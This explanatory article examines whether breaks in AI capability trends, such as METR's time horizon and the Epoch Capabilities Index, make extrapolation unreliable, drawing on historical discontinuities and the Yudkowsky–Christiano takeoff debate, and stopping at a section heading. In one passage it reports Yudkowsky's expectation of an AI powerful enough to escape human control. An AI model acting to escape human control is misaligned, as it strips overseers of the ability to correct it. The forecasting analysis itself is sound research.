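# Whether breaks in AI progress make extrapolating capability trends unreliable

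## What is a capability trend, and what counts as a break in it?

A capability trend is a series of scores that measure what the best AI systems could do at successive dates. Forecasters use these trends to estimate when AI might reach human-level general cognition, the ability to do nearly every kind of mental work that people do. They often extrapolate, which means fitting a line to past scores and assuming that the pattern continues. A break is any lasting departure from the fitted line. Progress might leap ahead, settle into a faster or slower pace, or nearly stop, and a forecaster who extends the old line past such a change will get the date wrong.

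Forecast dates help developers plan safety measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading AI developers have committed to measures that depend on what their systems can do. If a developer expects a dangerous ability in 2030 and it arrives in 2027, the developer has three fewer years to prepare than it planned for.

### From test to trend line

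A trend begins with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run an AI model on the benchmark and plot its score against the date the developer announced the model. They do the same for models from other years, usually keeping only those that were among the best when they came out. Then they fit a line, typically by regression, which finds the line closest to the points overall.

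Many AI charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are evenly spaced. A rising straight line on such a chart shows exponential growth, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. The line's equation is log(y) = a + b × t, or equivalently y = eᵃ × eᵇᵗ, where log is the natural logarithm, t is time and b is the slope. The doubling time is log(2)/b, or about 0.693/b. A steeper line therefore means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upward means that the doubling time is shrinking.

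### The time horizon

The best-known capability trend of this kind tracks the time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability as the length of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit testing organization METR, introduced the measure in 2025.

The original collection held 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a professional about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

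To find these lengths, the researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed each attempt. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers estimated a time for tasks that had no usable human time. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

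Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, a falling S-shape, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. Their formula can take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, and the fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 would have a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon would therefore be 30 minutes. For the real models in the 2025 study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but the two grew at almost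 the same rate.

A logarithmic axis is useful here because the horizons vary so widely. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached about 110 minutes, some 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary axis tall enough for o3, GPT-2 would be indistinguishable from zero.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organization posts its measurements, explains that the hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take. They don't measure how long an AI can work unattended, although people often read them that way. An AI that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes it several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because repetition doesn't make a task longer.

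The 50% is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and found that the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

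Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time before they reach saturation, the point at which strong models all score near the top and the scores no longer distinguish them. A forecaster who wants a long series must join results from old tests to results from new ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together. Suppose two models take both an easy test and a hard one, and a third takes only the hard one. We can use the first two models' results to estimate how much harder the hard test is, and so place the third model on the same scale as models that took only the easy test. The full method does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in α × (C − D), where C is the model's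 ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. Under this assumption, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores, without using release dates.

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI set the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores and changes in the slope of the trend are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line in ECI points is comparable to a straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon.

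Difficulty is based on human working time in the time horizon and is estimated from AI models' results in the ECI. On either measure, equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Whether a trend looks straight or bent depends partly on the scale, so a claim that progress has broken from its trend is a claim about a particular measure.

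### Kinds of break

The table shows invented scores for a technology that gains 2 units a year until year 3. The top row continues at that rate, and each of the other rows diverges from the top row at year 4.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Level jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 31 | 36 |
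| Plateau | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| New test | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

A level jump is a sudden gain equal to many months or years of progress at the earlier rate, after which progress resumes at that rate from a higher base. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. In the invented example here, the rate rises from 2 units a year to 5, but it can also fall. A plateau is a period in which progress nearly stops. The example's plateau lasts two years, and after growth returns to its old rate, the series stays two years behind the undisturbed series.

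The last row is a false break. The technology kept improving at its usual rate, but the testers switched to a harder test in year 4. They could check this by giving the year-3 system the new test too. If it scores 7, the gain from year 3 to year 4 is the usual 2 units.

AI measurement has a mild version of this. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed.

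### Measuring a jump in years

A gain of 40 units means little to someone who does not know the technology, so when AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched the history of technology for jumps, it converted them into years of earlier progress. If the earlier rate was 2 units a year, a sudden gain of 40 units is a 20-year jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the time since the last data point. The level jump in the table is a gain of 42 units in one year, which is 21 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the one year that passed makes it a 20-year jump.

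The subtraction keeps delayed progress from counting as a jump. If there is no progress for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress comes at once, the method records no jump.

For an exponential trend, we can convert a jump into time by counting doublings. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and a new model appears one month after the previous leader with a horizon eight times as long. An eightfold increase is three doublings, which would take 21 months at the earlier rate. It took one month, so the size of the jump is 20 months.

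Whether a result counts as a break depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. Consider the yearly scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The fifth score is on trend if the first four are read as steady doubling, but if they are read as linear growth averaging 2⅓ units a year, it represents about 3.4 years of progress in one year, a jump of about 2.4 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts leaned toward the exponential reading in ambiguous cases. It also reserved the word "robust" for jumps that clearly departed from an established trend, because a surprising point in sparse or erratic data may only show that the trend was poorly known.

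A single surprising point also cannot show whether the level has jumped or the slope has changed. The score of 21 in the slope-change row could be a small jump if the next score is 23. AI Impacts kept the old rate after one such surprise and adopted a faster one after two in a row. Ho and colleagues instead fit two connected line segments to the ECI-type scores, estimated from the data where the segments meet, and compared their slopes. On simulated data with no acceleration, this method still falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it as an alarm, to be checked against other evidence.

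### Why a change of slope matters most

Over two years, a quantity with a 7-month doubling time doubles about 3.4 times and grows by a factor of about 11, while one with a 4-month doubling time doubles six times and grows by a factor of 64. A time horizon that starts at two hours would reach about 22 hours at the slower rate and 128 hours, more than three working weeks, at the faster rate. The faster series would be about six times as large as the slower one after two years and about 35 times as large after four.

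An error in the level, unlike an error in the slope, shifts a forecast date by the same amount whether the forecast reaches two years ahead or ten. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by about eight months at a 7-month doubling time. Even a tenfold error would shift it by just under two years. A forecast can therefore be useful despite considerable doubt about AI's current level, provided that the slope is right and stays right.

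### Inputs, scores and effects

The trends discussed so far are all in test scores. Forecasters also extrapolate inputs, such as money and compute (the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI models), and effects on the world, such as job losses or scientific discoveries. A break in one of these trends doesn't necessarily appear in the others.

If chips become twice as expensive, developers can double their spending without getting more compute. They can still raise scores by finding better ways to use the compute they have. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year on their ability scale, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5, compared with an observed rise of 0.55. A halt in compute growth would almost certainly change the score trend, since other improvements would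 have to offset it exactly to prevent that, but scores could keep rising.

The link between scores and real-world effects is even looser. METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is, although some readers have drawn conclusions about both from it (The Star, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, 2026). An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can grade. The tasks also call for a newcomer's knowledge more than an insider's. When Kwa and colleagues gave real issues from their own software to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An AI that can do a task that takes a contractor an hour may therefore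 save the maintainer only a few minutes.

AI's effects can also break from their trend while scores rise smoothly. If a hospital won't let an AI read scans until it is right 99% of the time, a rise from 98% to 99% could lead the hospital to hand over the whole job within a year. Conversely, a new law could freeze AI use while scores keep rising.

### The assumption behind extrapolation

Any extrapolation assumes that the causes of the past trend will continue. In AI, these include growing compute, better algorithms, and the money and people behind both. A fitted line shows only their combined effect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability could fall below their own forecast if compute grows more slowly, or rise above it if AI contributes to AI research.

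A close fit to past data is only limited evidence that a trend will continue, because curves that nearly match early on can diverge later. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. For example, an exponential and an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 might both start at 1 and grow at nearly the same rate. When the exponential has doubled four times, to 16, the S-curve is at 15.8, and no realistic measurement of AI could distinguish them. After ten doublings, the exponential has passed 1,000 and the S-curve is at about 500. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its data, because when only the early part of the curve is available, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

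The error bars on an extrapolated trend do not cover the risk that the trend will change. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to software tasks that take a person a month, they got a central date of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounts for the limited number of tasks and models and for chance variation between runs. It does not include future changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tests resemble real work, which together account for most of the uncertainty that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

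## How often do technologies jump ahead of their trends, and is general intelligence a special case?

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI scores assumes that no level jump will interrupt it. Other technologies offer a rough check on that assumption because many have far longer records than AI. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched those records for jumps.

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of abrupt change and investigated those for which it could find data. For example, it looked up how many pounds of cotton one person could process in a day with a cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled, and classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. A researcher then judged which jumps were robust, meaning that they clearly departed from an established trend.

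### What the search found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends (the project's main page counts 38). Ten events produced large robust jumps and five others moderate robust ones. Another 48 events put some trend at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to make this very surprising.

The table lists the ten large robust jumps, with sizes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the main page.

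| Event | Date | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
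| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but contributed 14% of total progress.

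Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change came with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries electric current without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. After the 1987 jump, it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the association a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should doubt the trend's old rate of progress as well as its old level.

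The collection included two AI trends, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. The strength of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on just two earlier years.

### How some of the jumps happened

Before 1858, messages between New York and London went by sea and took more than a week. That year, a telegraph cable under the Atlantic carried messages for about six weeks before it failed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* found that the cable was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend in the time needed for a 140-character message.

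The jump disappears with a longer message. The first cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words. At that pace, 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, and anything longer would have traveled faster by ship. Engineers often rate communication links by multiplying the amount of data carried per second by the distance covered. On this measure, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

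The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress on one measure can produce a jump in another. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. But airplanes didn't have the necessary range of about 1,600 miles until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the first flight added sixteen years of improvement in airplane speed to the transatlantic record at once.

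Missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic by the shortest route it must first reach about 7,000 knots. The fastest airliner of 1945 flew at 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore almost certain to break the speed record for Atlantic crossings by a huge margin. Extrapolating from earlier crossings would have missed this jump, but, as Grace points out, someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

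Nuclear weapons jumped ahead of the trend for a different reason. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy, and they needed a minimum mass of material to work at all. By weight, chemical explosives had improved from half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years, while the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The weapons were so expensive, though, that AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

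### The same ships on two curves

The size of British warships shows how much a jump can depend on the curve assumed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the Royal Navy's largest ships from 1637 to 1876. The researchers first treated growth in tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity, as linear until 1804 and exponential afterward, and found eleven jumps of more than ten years. For displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, they found six.

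They then tried a hyperbola, a curve that steepens so quickly that it reaches infinity at a definite date. Their formula was:

1/T³ = c × year + d

Here T is tonnage, and c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. Because c is negative, the right-hand side falls in a straight line toward zero, and as it does, T must grow without limit. The last column of the table gives the value of the left-hand side for five of the ships.

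| Year | Ship | Tonnage | Jump against a linear or exponential trend | 1/T³, in trillionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1701 | *Royal Sovereign* | 1,883 | 11 years | 150 |
| 1804 | *Hibernia* | 2,530 | 25 years | 62 |
| 1839 | *Queen* | 3,104 | 41 years | 33 |
| 1852 | *Duke of Wellington* | 3,759 | 41 years | 19 |
| 1860 | *Warrior* | 6,039 | 77 years | 4.5 |

From 1701 to 1852, the last column falls almost linearly, by a little under 0.9 a year. Measured against the hyperbola, no ship in either series is more than ten years early. *Warrior*, one of the first two armored warships with iron hulls, is nine years ahead of trend instead of 77.

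This doesn't make the hyperbola the right model. The fitted curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so a ship of any size can be ahead of it by at most the number of years left until then. The *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship of 1858, was over 400 years ahead of the exponential but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, which was the maximum possible. The ship lost money, and more than forty years passed before anyone built one that was larger by most measures. A forecaster using the hyperbola in 1855 would have been less surprised by the next few ships than one using the exponential, but would have been badly wrong soon afterward.

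Nuño Sempere had the same difficulty with travel speed records in *Discontinuous Progress*. Sempere found about four jumps when comparing the records with a straight-line trend, but thought a steepening curve was the more natural fit.

### How far to trust the base rate

AI Impacts deliberately looked for cases of abrupt change, so its 32% figure does not measure the rate for technologies in general. It searched Google Images for graphs with sudden steps and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered the public $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

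Much of the data came from sources the researchers hadn't thoroughly checked, and they corrected so many errors that they expected to find more. Grace still thought the broad picture was right and would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. Missing data could also hide jumps that happened in periods with no surviving measurements.

Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including the less clear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A builder can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired a small payload with poor accuracy and wore out its barrels quickly. An AI benchmark that tests one narrow skill might jump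 for similar reasons while a broad index such as the ECI stays on trend.

The ten-year threshold also suits slow technologies better than AI. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. An AI model that jumped ten years ahead of the trend would raise the time horizon from two hours to about 290,000 hours, or some 145 years of full-time work. A two-year jump, from two hours to about 22, would make many forecasts badly wrong, but AI Impacts would not have counted it. The low rate of large jumps is evidence against a sudden ten-year jump in AI, but it provides little evidence about the smaller jumps that matter to someone forecasting AI in the 2030s.

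### A second estimate

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. The jumps seemed big in 12 technologies (24% of the list), including aviation, radar and transistors.

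Sempere guessed that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' test for large robust jumps. That gives 4 out of 50, which Sempere rounded to about 10%. The first big jump came, on average, 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, so a technology that jumps at some point has roughly a 1% chance of doing so in any given year.

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of ever having a large robust jump to 30% and the yearly rate to 2%, while admitting he had no principled method for the adjustment. Together, these numbers imply a 5% to 6% chance of such a jump over ten years.

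One weakness is that a single person judged all 50 technologies, mostly from Wikipedia articles. Sempere suspected that someone with an interest in jumps would see too many of them. A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two projects' results on seven technologies that both had examined and that Sempere considered likely to have had big jumps. AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three, all large and robust. That is close to Sempere's guess of a third, but seven cases are too few to be strong evidence.

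The same researcher wondered whether the list mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field, such as AI, contains many technologies and so has more chances to include a jump. Sempere sorted the list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each group. Only medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group, at 29% compared with 10%.

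Sempere had raised the estimate for AI partly because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. One reader disagreed, because GPT-3's accuracy in predicting text had followed a known relationship between accuracy and the resources used in training. Any jump would have had to come from spending, and the reader thought a large jump in spending was also unlikely. The biggest AI projects then cost about $100 million. If a secret American program had just finished spending a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much, it would still have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in training compute. This calculation is reassuring only by AI Impacts' standard of what counts as a jump, because four years is a long time in AI.

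Another commenter thought the question was nearly useless, because with enough hindsight almost any development can look gradual on some graph. European shipbuilders may have developed large ships step by step, but the ships were a shock to the Aztecs. This objection has force for people who aren't watching the trend, but less for a forecaster, whose task is to find a measure that gives warning in time.

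### Why general intelligence might be different

These base rates apply to AI only if AI resembles the technologies in the samples. The best-known dispute on this point is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built extremely powerful AI. Yudkowsky criticized the essay section by section in a 2021 exchange with Christiano.

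Christiano's central claim is that developers can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology a little earlier, and competition gives them a reason to do so. For example, if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that was merely transformative, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

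*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that largely sides with Christiano, explains why technologies usually improve smoothly. Most combine many small inventions and work tolerably well without some of them. Each invention may arrive suddenly while the product improves gradually, as guns did over several centuries. The essay describes two exceptions. If few people are working on a problem, a small team can make several advances in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did. And some devices, such as nuclear weapons, can't work at all until every part is in place. Many well-funded developers are working on AI, so a jump would probably require general intelligence to resemble the second exception.

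Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may well be a special case. In 2008 he described it as a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds "the last gear". A nuclear reactor shows how a tiny final improvement can matter. If each splitting atom causes 0.999 others to split, on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original rate after 10,000 rounds. If that average is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky applies this comparison to AI that improves itself, but his wider point is that nearly complete technologies often have almost none of the effect of complete ones. He notes that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

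AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability) argues that a predictable payoff attracts effort. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 meters per second, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but the value a buyer gets per dollar would not. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since their explosive power per pound jumped but their power per dollar did not clearly jump. The argument assumes that developers know roughly where the threshold is and what lies beyond it, which is doubtful for a form of intelligence that no one has built.

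A related argument is that one important insight is still missing. Yudkowsky's examples of past insights include the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. He says AlphaGo contained little that was new in AI but still broke the trend in Go. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of that jump. Christiano also thinks AI has historically depended less on single insights than on the accumulation of smaller ones. AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things without causing jumps, so anyone making this argument would need to show both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

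Others expect the jump to come at a threshold of generality, where an AI can learn to do almost anything rather than a fixed set of tasks. Christiano expects developers to cross it early, with weak systems, because if generality is so useful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but doubts that such systems would stay weak for long, because a company that saw a promising result could put a hundred times as much compute into it. The first general AI might also be far better than early humans were at coding and arithmetic.

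### Apes and humans

The main evidence for a generality threshold comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA and separated recently in evolutionary terms. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, but those brains can also design nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a brain's design can enable many kinds of thinking at once, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

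Christiano answers that natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, not those that were good at science or engineering, and that a trait that isn't under selection can change abruptly when circumstances change. But AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development should be much more useful than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts makes the same point and also questions whether individual brains explain human success at all. Language lets people share discoveries and build on them over generations, so humans' advantage may belong largely to groups.

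Yudkowsky replies that a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't establish that engineering progress will be smooth. He thinks Christiano has only assumed that smoothness is the default, and would need to describe how effort turns into ability under each process. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later critique of Christiano's answer, ends with its author only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast transition. That small shift seems about right for a single case. Human evolution shows that at least one path to general intelligence has a steep section, but not that the path from current AI systems does.

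One version of the argument is that if somewhat larger brains made humans so much more capable, more computing hardware might do the same for AI. AI Impacts answers that developers would already have used such a cheap method, and would be running very large systems well before AI reached human level.

### AI Impacts' verdict, and what has changed since

AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing but called the question open. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gives a fast transition about a one-in-three chance.

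AI Impacts wrote its assessment before it finished the historical search, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. In several of its replies, it argues that if some mechanism caused jumps, history would contain more of them. The finished search found 63 events, which weakens those replies, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought.

AI Impacts considered the argument that an AI must reach a minimum standard in every skill a job requires before it can replace a person, by which time it may be far better than people at some of those skills. It rejected the argument partly for lack of historical parallels. The argument has gained support because the transatlantic airplane and the ballistic missile are close parallels. For both, range was the last requirement to be met, and speed was already far ahead. Similarly, an AI may write reports in seconds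 but make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. If it became reliable enough, the speed of that work could jump even though reliability had improved gradually. AI Impacts also objected that people can often use an AI for the parts of a job it does well and do the rest themselves, and this objection still applies.

### What the record of language models adds

The history of language models so far supports Christiano's premise that weaker versions come first. Many models came between GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3, which had one of 110 minutes in 2025, and several of them were useful enough to sell. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often released competing models within months of one another, as one would expect from an argument based on competition.

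Language models have also weakened the idea that generality comes last. GPT-3 could attempt translation, programming and essay writing long before any model did them all well. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that GPT-3 was general in a way, but called its generality "weirdly shallow" and said that such models did not yet generalize much beyond the areas covered by their training data. By August 2025, GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert a little over two hours, so GPT-3's successors have improved greatly without a visible change in kind.

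The premise that intelligence might rest on one simple method has held up better, though not in a way that makes a jump more likely. Developers have used variants of the transformer for text, images, computer code and much else. AI Impacts had noted that if researchers already had the essential method, the remaining work would mostly be adding hardware, which would ordinarily produce gradual progress. Much of what happened after GPT-2 fits this description.

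None of this rules out a threshold at a higher level. In Yudkowsky's view, scores need not leave their trend before AI reaches the threshold. He expects world economic output to stay on its usual path until an AI powerful enough to escape human control appears. Both he and Christiano would therefore predict smooth progress below human level, so such progress can count against a threshold only at levels that AI has already passed.

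## Has the AI trend already changed, and is it about to flatten?

The AI trend probably broke in 2024, when the time horizon's doubling time roughly halved, though the break was too small to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, a type of model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Scores on several measures have risen faster since then. But some researchers argue that AI is on an S-curve and will soon level off.

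### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability. The first two are the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics tests and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code.

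| Curve | Score at time t | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and others | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | Constant rate or one bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c log t) | Very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady speed-up |
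| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Speed-up that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at date t₀ |

Because the time horizon enters as a logarithm, the exponential curve has a special meaning there: the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always comes closer to the data used to fit it. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve on scores not used to fit it. For the ECI, it fit all eight curves to the scores up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error on the later scores. It then added the next score, fit the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months.

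Epoch AI checked whether the ranking depended on one or two models by repeating the comparison with some of the data left out. It also tried four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the other. Several continuously accelerating curves also predicted well, though, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because progress continues steadily at the new rate after a single change of slope but keeps accelerating without limit on a hyperbola.

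The split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI fit the curves only to past scores, but when it chose where to divide the models, in 2026, it already knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line.

The comparison also had few ways to detect a slowdown. Epoch AI restricted five of the eight curves so that they could not bend downward, and none of the eight levels off at a ceiling. The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but it barely tests whether a plateau is coming.

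On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is adjusted toward whatever earned a reward, at such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the comparison could have missed a real break.

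The three measures that sped up draw mainly on programming and mathematics. Both fields have many verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, so they suit reinforcement learning well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

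The timing does not point to a single cause either, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more compute while answering, and released models that wrote out their reasoning, all within the same few months. Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as shorthand for all of these changes.

### Different companies, different dates

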